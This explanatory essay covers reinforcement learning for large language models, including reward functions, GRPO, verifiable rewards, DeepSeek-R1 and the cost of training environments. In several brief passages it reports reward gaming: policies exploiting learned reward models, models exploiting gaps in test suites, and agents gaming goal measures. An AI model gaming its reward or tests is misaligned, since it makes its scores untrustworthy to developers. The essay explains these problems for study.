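# Hand-written rewards and active data collection as limits on training large models with reinforcement learning

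## The reward and the fresh experience that reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that grades the outcome, and adjusts itself so that actions with good grades become more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and backgammon, to control robots, and more recently to improve language models that had first learned to predict text. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer only needs to be able to rate solutions, not produce them, so the program's skill is not limited by that of a human teacher.

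Reinforcement learning usually has two requirements. Someone has to supply the rule that grades the program's attempts, called the reward function, and the program has to keep producing new attempts throughout training. Both requirements follow from how the program learns.

### A model that writes programs

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, on problems from programming competitions. The model writes a program for each problem, and a computer runs it on a few public tests, each an input with its correct output. If a test fails, the model receives the results and any error messages and tries again, up to three tries in all. The computer then runs the last program on a private set of tests, and the grade depends on whether it passes every test.

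The *state* s_t is the situation at step t, which here is the problem together with any earlier programs and their test results. The *action* a_t is what the model does next, which here is to write a program. The *policy* π, here the language model itself, is the rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The *reward* r(s_t, a_t) is the number given after an action. Gehring and colleagues set it at 1 if the final program passed every test, −1 if it failed any, and −0.2 for an earlier reply that contained no valid code.

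Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of reward:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

The sum, called the *discounted return*, runs over the steps of one episode, from the first reading of the problem to the final grade. A model might earn −0.2 for invalid code on its first try, 0 for a valid program that fails a public test on its second, and 1 for passing everything on its third. If γ is 1, its return is −0.2 + 0 + 1 = 0.8. E stands for the average over all episodes that policy π might produce.

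The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps, to measure how far ahead rewards still matter. Tasks without an end need a discount to keep the sum of rewards finite. Gehring and colleagues' coding episodes end after at most three tries, so they left γ at 1, which means no discounting. Most work on language models does the same.

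Papers on language models divide the same process into steps of different sizes. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, and the state as the prompt plus the text so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common alternative, in which a whole answer is one action and the episode ends after a single step. The network is the same either way, but counting by tokens makes it easier to see that training has to spread the credit or blame for a single grade, given at the end, over everything the model wrote before it. The number of steps between an action and the outcome used to judge it is the *horizon*, and credit is harder to assign when the horizon is long.

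### Acting, scoring and updating

A grade means little by itself. A program that passes its tests is no news if the model nearly always solves that problem, and it is very informative if the model nearly always fails. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each outcome with what the policy usually achieves. The *value function* V(s) is the return the policy can expect from state s onwards. A companion function, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. Their difference is the *advantage*:

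A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the model writes 16 programs for one problem and 4 of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing program has an estimated advantage of 0.75 and each failing one an advantage of −0.25. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) calculates these differences and divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving about 1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 programs fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, however much compute the attempts used. Instead of comparing programs within a group, Gehring and colleagues trained a value function alongside the policy to predict the expected return.

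The advantages then steer the change to the network's weights. Leaving the discount aside, the direction of steepest improvement in J is

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · A(s_t, a_t)]

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would make action a more probable in state s. Multiplying it by the advantage makes better-than-usual actions more probable and worse-than-usual ones less probable. In each turn of the loop, the policy writes programs, the tests score them, and the update changes the policy, which then writes the next batch.

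In deriving the formula, Shen and colleagues show that the workings of the environment drop out because they do not depend on the network's weights. Training therefore needs only the scores that compilers and test suites return, not a mathematical model of how they work. The drawback is that E is an average over episodes produced by the *current* policy, and estimating it usually means running that policy to generate new episodes. Each update changes the policy, so the programs already on disk are samples from the old one.

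Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this logic strictly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. At each step, their model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, and they used each program for only one update. Over 768 steps, the model wrote 786,432 programs for a training set of 3,521 problems. These runs used small models, with 4 or 7 billion parameters.

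The loop can strengthen a skill without giving the model worked examples to copy. Before training, the largest model of Gehring and colleagues, with 70 billion parameters, solved 26.2% of the test problems in three independent tries and 27.4% when it could read the error messages between tries, so the messages hardly helped. After training, it solved 30.3% with independent tries and 40.1% with error messages. In this stage of training, the model was given no corrected programs, and the reward was higher for episodes in which its own repairs worked.

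Most training of this kind on language models also includes a brake. The model starts with a great deal of ability that it picked up from text, and an unrestrained chase after reward can damage it. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point ρ is the *KL divergence*:

KL(π‖ρ) = E[log π(a|s) − log ρ(a|s)]

with the average over actions that π chooses. It is zero when the two policies agree. A word to which the trained policy gives twice its original probability contributes log 2, or about 0.69, each time it comes up. Gehring and colleagues subtracted a multiple β of this log-ratio from the reward. A large β, as Lambert explains, holds the model near its start, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Li and colleagues did without the brake altogether, so it is a common choice more than a part of the definition.

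### Learning from data that already exist

Language models acquire most of their knowledge through a simpler kind of training than reinforcement learning. The model predicts each word of a passage from the words before it, and the passage itself contains the right answer. The data exist before training starts, and nothing the model does adds to them.

*Behavioural cloning*, the imitation of demonstrations, applies the same method to actions. To clone competition programmers, one would collect their submitted programs and train the model to reproduce them. Given N recorded pairs of a state s_i and the expert's action a_i, Roy writes the objective as maximising the average of log π(a_i|s_i), the log-probability that the policy π assigns to the expert's action.

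The gradient of the imitation objective and the formula for ∇J both contain the term ∇log π(a|s). Imitation gives every recorded action equal weight, but reinforcement learning weights each action by its advantage, which cannot be computed without a reward. Reinforcement learning also samples its actions from the policy instead of taking them from recorded data, so the policy must act to produce fresh experience.

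Letting a model act during training can help even when no reward is involved. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a known result about an imitator that makes mistakes at a rate ε on the kind of states in its training data. Over an episode of H steps, the best general upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the imitator instead acts during training and an expert labels the correct action in each state it reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the two terms are 100 and 1. They differ because one mistake can lead the imitator to a state that no demonstration covered, where the 1% rate no longer holds and more mistakes follow. These are worst-case figures, and the second method needs an expert to provide labels, but they explain why a policy trained on many perfect demonstrations may still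 be fragile.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Algorithms differ in how strictly they require fresh attempts. *On-policy* learning uses only data from the current policy, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. *Off-policy* learning can use data from other policies. In its classic form, the program stores attempts by its earlier versions and trains on all of them while the current version adds more. In *offline* learning, the algorithm receives a static dataset, collected once by any means, and has to find the best policy it can without any new attempts.

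An offline learner of programming might start from an archive of submissions, each with a verdict. Like imitation, this approach learns from existing data, but it also uses the verdicts and aims to do better than the people who wrote the submissions. To do better, the learner has to act differently from them, so it must estimate the results of actions that may not appear in the data. Its success depends partly on *coverage*, the degree to which the dataset contains the situations and actions that a good policy would visit.

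In practice, on-policy and off-policy learning overlap. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that Gehring and colleagues used, makes several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the batch comes from an older policy, so PPO weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Shen and colleagues note that these weights become extreme as the two policies drift apart. PPO therefore removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band, and it still needs a new batch after several updates.

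### Two meanings of "active learning"

Levine (2021) writes in *Understanding the World Through Action* that reinforcement learning requires "an active learning paradigm" that is hard to combine with large and diverse datasets. *Active* here means the agent gathers its own data by acting, and "active data collection" is a less ambiguous name for this.

In much of machine learning, "active learning" means saving human effort by having a program choose which examples a person should label. A hospital with ten thousand unlabelled X-rays might let a program pick out the few hundred it classifies with the least confidence and send only those to a radiologist. The X-rays already exist, so the program doesn't have to act in the world to collect them. Active learning in Levine's sense is a burden, because every round of training has to wait for new experience.

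### The two demands

Someone must define what counts as success. Programming is a favourable case because a program can test the result, but writing the reward rule still takes work. Gehring and colleagues dropped 669 of their 13,328 training problems because they lacked tests. They kept the private tests out of the feedback so that the model could not score by copying expected outputs, and they added the −0.2 penalty after early runs produced invalid code. Li and colleagues tried grading by the share of tests passed, which gives a signal more often than all-or-nothing grading, but found no reliable gain in the end. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) deals with problems that lack trusted tests, where the standard reward cannot be applied. Defining success is harder for a large general model because it takes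 on many tasks, and each needs its own definition.

The policy must also keep acting in order to learn. For a model that writes code, this takes little besides computing time. A robot, however, has to move real objects. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a half-trained policy treat patients. The requirement is also harder to meet for a large general model, which needs a great deal of varied data. A policy that gathers its own data would have to collect equally varied data again each time it changed.

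## The case for learning by action and the case for learning by prediction

Writing rewards and collecting new experience take a lot of work, while a great deal of text and video already exists. Researchers who want to build general models by reinforcement learning therefore have to show that a model learns something by acting that it would not learn by predicting stored data. Other researchers think a model should learn how the world works by prediction, because a reward carries too little information for a large network to learn much from it.

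### Levine's argument from usefulness

Levine starts from two lessons of recent machine learning. The first is that large, generic models trained on a lot of data usually do better than models with researchers' own ideas about the problem built in. The second is that datasets that need human labels can grow only as fast as people can label them. The usual way around labelling is *self-supervised learning*, in which the training targets come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text.

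Levine thinks learning by prediction still has a human bottleneck, because someone has to invent the prediction task. For images, a common task is to decide whether two altered pictures come from the same original. Devising this task took insight, and the task is only indirectly related to anything a user might later want.

Levine argues that models are useful because they help people or machines make decisions that change something in the world, so a better general training objective would push a model to learn whatever is most useful for changing the world. Reinforcement learning trains agents to choose actions that bring about outcomes. Levine expects that an agent able to control its surroundings in many different ways will have had to learn cause and effect.

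A predictor can rely on any correlation that holds in its records, but an agent that intervenes finds out which correlations it can use to change an outcome. For example, a barometer's needle falls before rain, so a network can forecast the weather quite well from the needle alone. If an agent tried to keep the afternoon dry by holding the needle up, it would rain anyway, and the agent would learn that moving the needle doesn't prevent rain.

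Whether an agent gains understanding by learning control depends on how many different things it has to control. A robot that always finds the same cup in the same place can succeed by repeating one arm movement. Levine's claim is about agents that pursue many outcomes, and the paper supports it by reasoning, not by experiment. The fact that decisions are useful also doesn't prove that a model must learn by making them. Medical students, for example, learn a lot of anatomy from books before they treat anyone.

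Levine also says that reinforcement learning in its usual form cannot do this job because of its two demands. Hand-written rewards limit how much an agent can learn without supervision. Having to collect fresh experience in the real world limits how well the agent generalises, so many researchers turn to simulators, where it has little chance to learn how the real world works. Levine proposes that agents practise reaching outcomes they choose themselves and learn from stored data.

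### A single reward and many abilities

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, goes further and proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of its examples is a squirrel rewarded only for food. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals. If the hypothesis is right, a designer could write one simple reward, and an agent in a rich environment would learn the abilities it needs to maximise it.

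An early reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its proponents offered no specific evidence. The complaint has some force, because almost any ability helps an animal survive somehow, so it is easy to describe the ability afterwards as serving a reward. The hypothesis also sets no limit on the experience required. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce squirrels, and learning from a reward that is enough in principle may take more experience than a finite budget allows.

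### Rewards from measured effects

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned this general claim into a programme. They granted that an agent optimizing one fixed reward signal does not look like a general assistant that users can steer, but argued that imitation alone probably cannot take a model past human ability in many important fields. New theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data, so an agent has to generate its own data, which must improve as the agent does.

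Silver and Sutton mainly propose *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of a model's answer. Today an expert often judges the answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and expect it to limit what an agent can achieve, since the agent cannot learn a better strategy if the rater fails to see its merit. For a cake recipe, an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement, while a report from someone who ate the cake is grounded. People can therefore still supply the reward, as long as they report consequences.

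A user might ask for help with fitness. A neural network would choose and combine signals such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and output a single number as the reward. The agent would learn to raise that number over months. Meanwhile, the user would say how satisfied they were, and a slower outer loop would use these reports to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning in this way.

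This shifts the work of writing a reward but doesn't remove it. A person or a learned network still has to select heart rate and sleep as measures of fitness and set their relative weights. Silver and Sutton compare the process with people setting goals for one another and revising them when somebody games the system, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They treat fresh experience as the whole point of the method. They accept that gathering it can be slow, since a new drug needs real trials however quickly an AI designs it, and suggest that the delay might slow AI self-improvement.

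Advocates of learning by action draw their best evidence from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing the human games from AlphaGo's training and relying on self-play raised its rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. They are investors in Silver's new company, which plans to use no human data. The later Go program also had a different network design, so the gain may not come entirely from removing the human games. In Go and formal proof, a program can judge every attempt and another attempt takes only computing time, so these fields avoid most of the difficulty that a fitness assistant would face.

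### How much a reward can teach

Language models acquired their breadth through prediction. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), developers scaled up this kind of training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Without hand-written rewards, the models learned subjects as varied as Greek philosophy and particle physics, as well as abilities that their developers discovered only after release.

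Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long explained this kind of result by counting the information in each training sample. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022) puts the information at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions in self-supervised learning. LeCun compares the three to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced (2019) quotes the reasoning behind this: "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." On this view, a network that only has to predict an occasional score gets too little information to set a huge number of weights.

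For language models the sum is easy to do. If an attempt passes its test with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.81 when p is 0.25 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01. So the 16 programs in the earlier example, of which 4 passed, provide about 13 bits between them. A text of a thousand words has a target at every word. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes up to about 16 bits. Once a model has learned which words usually follow which, the Oxford essay estimates, each token still offers about 3. If each word counts as one token, the text provides roughly 3,000 bits.

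| Training signal | Tokens | Bits in total | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a text, late in training | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 3 |
| Pass or fail on a short answer | 1,000 | at most 1 | at most 0.001 |
| Pass or fail after long reasoning | 10,000 | at most 1 | at most 0.0001 |
| Pass or fail on a long task with tools | 1,000,000 | at most 1 | at most 0.000001 |

Prediction's advantage over reinforcement learning is largest at the start of training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates the bits a model learns per unit of computing as samples per unit of computing times bits per sample. Reinforcement learning does badly on both, because a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to obtain one sample, and for most of training that sample carries little information. Suppose an untrained model guesses the next token at random from 100,000. Seeing the right token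 gives it about 16.6 bits, while learning only whether its guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the Oxford essay draws only cautious conclusions from them. A model may fail to absorb most of the information in a text, and partial credit can add a few bits to a reward. Some bits are also more useful than others, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment teaches almost nothing, while the verdict on a task is always relevant to that task. LeCun's later work gives another reason for caution, because most of the millions of bits in a video describe details, such as the movement of individual leaves, that he now wants models to ignore because nobody can predict them.

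Training by reward has clearly improved language models at mathematics and programming, so the count doesn't show that reward is useless. The Oxford essay suggests that reward teaches narrow skills in depth and prediction teaches broadly. DeepMind's early Atari agents played single games at superhuman level, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. This counts against *Reward Is Enough*, though its proponents could answer that an Atari game is not a rich environment. The argument is strongest against learning everything from reward, as Silver's company intends to do, and much weaker against giving rewards to a model that already knows a lot.

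### What stored data leave out

Training data must also cover what the model needs to know, and no amount of text covers events that happened after it was collected. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that every finite dataset is incomplete, because there is no end to the facts about the world, and becomes outdated as the world changes. They expect models trained on such data to have blind spots wherever the data have gaps. Their example is an assistant that searches the web, buys products and books taxis. If it learned from a fixed set of conversations, it would soon be out of date on new products, current events and even changes in the language.

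Jiang and colleagues propose *exploration*, a deliberate search for data from which the model can still learn. An inner loop trains the model on the data it has, and an outer loop looks for more, ideally on tasks that the model hasn't already solved but that aren't hopelessly hard. The proposal is a reply to those who would rely on stored text, but it also criticises reinforcement learning as people usually practise it. An agent in a fixed simulator has the same trouble, they say, because it can explore only what the simulator's builders put in. The outer loop needs no reward in the usual sense, and people can run it themselves by deciding which pages to collect next. Some blind spots can therefore be addressed with newer data, without an agent that acts.

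Sutton made a related case in a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, a former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. The founders rely on what they call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton complains that language models stop learning when their developers release them. He also calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the program that generates the data is tiny compared with the world.

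The interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and refine the result on real roads, and that people get thousands of years of accumulated knowledge from school. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them, and that an agent should learn its own simulator from experience. The two sides disagreed less about schooling than it seemed. Javed accepts pretraining but objects to stopping there, and Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. Sutton's view therefore differs from Silver's plan to start with no human data.

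In a 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine also suggested that stored text works so well because it records the products of human thinking. A model that predicts text can copy some of that thinking without first learning for itself how the world works, while a model that predicts video cannot. If this is right, the success of text prediction is a poor guide to how well prediction will work in robotics, or for any knowledge that nobody has yet written down.

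### LeCun's world models

LeCun agrees that text is a special case, and so does not defend language models. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records him saying in May 2025 that scaling them up will not lead to human-level AI, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports the same view in April 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he admits he was surprised that simple prediction works so well for text. He explains that a vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. No one knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video.

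LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns an observation into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another predicts the next description from the current one. Prediction would be trivial if the first network described every observation identically, so training has to make the descriptions keep as much information as possible.

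Such a predictor becomes a *world model* when it also takes an action as input and predicts the action's result. The system can then try out sequences of actions in the model and choose one that reaches a target, even if it has never practised the task. LeCun also gives action a role in learning. When a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action and correct its prediction, much as babies drop toys from a high chair to see them fall.

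LeCun, Levine and Sutton therefore all want a model that knows what its actions cause, but they disagree about how it should learn this. LeCun would have it learn from its prediction errors and need a goal only when it plans. Levine doubts that prediction should come first and goals later, because a model that predicts the world accurately may still fail to change it as intended. For example, it might predict the sky behind a robot in great detail and still misjudge the friction of a door handle.

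The achievements of recent language models do not settle the matter. LeCun criticizes "pure" language models, which write one word after another without searching for a good answer. He no longer considers a system a pure language model if it produces many candidates and uses another network to pick the best, and he accepts that a computer can check programs and proofs. Success at writing programs and proofs is therefore compatible with his view. This distinction also makes his view harder to test, since a critic can always say that a successful system is no longer a pure language model.

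### Goals that no reward can express

*Reward Is Enough* assumes that a reward can express the goal. This older assumption is known as the *reward hypothesis*. Sutton gave it its usual form, which is that what we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is about goals, so it could be true even if maximising reward never produced general intelligence.

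*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues, shows that some tasks can't be expressed with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. In one example, a robot may start on any square of a grid, and its task is to pick a direction and keep to it. Always going north is an acceptable policy, and so is always going east, south or west. If a Markov reward made all four policies optimal, north and east would both be optimal moves on every square. A robot that went north on some squares and east on others would then also earn the maximum reward, even though it changes direction. So no Markov reward on this grid can make all four straight routes optimal without also making some routes that turn optimal.

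The failure depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes the robot's previous direction, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction expresses the task. A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might follow. Abel and colleagues proved that each definition allows tasks that no reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that, for a given small environment, find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

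In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences among possible courses of events, including gambles between them, if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the designer can compare any two options, the comparisons do not run in circles, mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not reverse it, and no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain.

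The fifth condition concerns delay. Suppose outcome A is worth 10 now, outcome B is worth 4 now, and waiting one step halves the value of either. One gamble gives a two-thirds chance of A after the step and a one-third chance of B at once. A second gamble swaps A and B. Ignoring any reward for the step itself, which is the same in both, the first is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 4 and the second ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10. Both come to about 4.67, so the designer has to be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, so their result is more permissive than the usual setting with a single discount γ.

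Reasonable people break these conditions. For example, a factory owner violates the last of the four standard axioms by refusing to accept any added risk of injury for any increase in output. Any single number that adds up output and injuries will trade one for the other at some rate. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply to Silver and colleagues, favours vector rewards, which keep such aims as separate numbers, but someone then has to decide how the agent should choose when the numbers conflict. Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer who wants a good essay or a tidy kitchen still has to find it.

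## The view that rewards should be written as programs that check results

For many useful tasks, a program can check the result even though nobody could spell out a good way of reaching it. A program can verify a proof, run tests on code, or compare a calculation with an answer key. Designers can therefore write rewards for these tasks even if they can't write one for a good essay. Some researchers conclude that people should keep writing rewards by hand, but only rewards that check results. Researchers call these scores *verifiable rewards* and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Checkable reward" is a plainer term for the same thing.

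### Why test the outcome

A program that compares two answers takes almost no compute to run, so it can grade millions of attempts. It gives the same answer the same score every time, and when a score looks wrong, an engineer can read the code to find out why.

The main alternative is a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how people or other models would judge an output. Its scores are estimates, and a policy trained against them for long enough tends to produce outputs that the network overrates. Checking a whole-number answer against an answer key leaves much less room for this. Test suites have gaps that models find, but an engineer can close a gap after seeing it.

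Rewarding only the result also leaves the model free to choose its method. Older rewards for robots often gave points for intermediate steps, such as moving the gripper closer to a cup, and so built in the designer's idea of how to do the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, separates three ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text: imitating examples, which teaches it form; using a learned judge, which teaches it taste; and using a program that checks results, which teaches it judgement.

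### How GRPO uses passes and failures

Most of this work on language models uses GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, or a close variant. Suppose the task is a competition problem with a known answer. The current policy writes eight attempts, each with its own reasoning. A program extracts the final answer from each one and gives 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Two attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of attempt i is

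A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Each pass therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These are the same values as for the 16 programs earlier, because a quarter of those also passed. The advantages sum to zero, since two passes at +1.73 balance six failures at −0.58.

GRPO then changes the network's weights to increase the average, over the eight attempts, of

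min(w_i A_i, clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

minus a multiple β of the KL divergence from a reference policy. Here w_i is the probability that the updated policy gives to attempt i, divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. It starts at 1. If ε is 0.2, making a passing attempt more likely improves the objective until w_i reaches 1.2, where its term stops growing at 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08. For a failing attempt, the incentive to make it less likely ends at 0.8. PPO limits its updates in the same way.

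GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If a passing attempt contains a wrong turn that the model later corrected, the update makes both the wrong turn and the correction more likely, and such errors average out only over many attempts. However, GRPO doesn't need the separate value network that PPO trains. That network is typically as large as the policy, so leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computing needed, as Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

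The size of the advantages depends on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a large positive weight, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing, as in the earlier case of 16 failed programs.

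### Tasks of the right difficulty

If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 8 contains no success about 85% of the time. A group of 64 contains none about 27% of the time, but takes eight times as much compute to generate. Easy tasks also often give every attempt in a group the same result, since a policy with a 95% pass rate gets all eight right about two times in three. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on reusing experience from earlier training runs, identifies the "massive amounts of sampling" needed to find successful attempts as a problem.

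Developers therefore need tasks that their current model sometimes solves. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Buyers may want proof that a person has solved a task without seeing the answer, because a task that nobody has solved may be impossible. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

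A good collection of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. Some tasks with a 0% pass rate become useful later, which is one reason to collect tasks of varied difficulty. A program that generates tasks can also adjust their difficulty. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system called RLVE that makes its problems harder whenever the model's accuracy exceeds 90%. This works for puzzles whose difficulty can be set directly, but making a real software bug slightly harder to fix is much more difficult.

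### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known demonstration that checkable rewards can teach reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained one of them, R1-Zero, from a base model called DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

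R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The *accuracy reward* tested the result. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the right one. For competition programming, a compiler and test cases checked the code. The *format reward* required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, but neither part graded the reasoning itself.

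Guo and colleagues chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process.

At each step, the policy trained on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its score reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and only the most common answer counted. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's.

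The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its own work. At one point the word "wait" became much more frequent in its reasoning. Nobody had directly rewarded length or rechecking. The reward doesn't explain all of the improvement. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain came from having more room to reason. The base model had also already learned a great deal of mathematics, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain was new ability.

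R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed Chinese with English. The researchers first trained the second model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, although it slightly lowered performance. Even in this favourable case, people had to notice a problem that the correctness test missed and write another rule for it.

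### Who builds the tasks, and for how much

Guo and colleagues concluded that the potential of a base model depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Someone still has to make the questions and verifiers. For mathematics, these can be a list of problems with answers. Training a model to use software requires an *environment*, which consists of a task, the tools for doing it and a grader. To train a model to work with spreadsheets, for instance, a developer might build a copy of Excel, load it with sales data, ask for a table of revenue by region and have a program compare the result with a reference solution.

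Barber and Denain found four groups doing this work: specialised start-ups, older data-labelling companies, the AI laboratories' own staff, and software companies that build environments around their own products. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments. Some hire programmers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

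| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money than it saves. Environments are still a small expense compared with computing as a whole. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year, while OpenAI's research computing is projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026.

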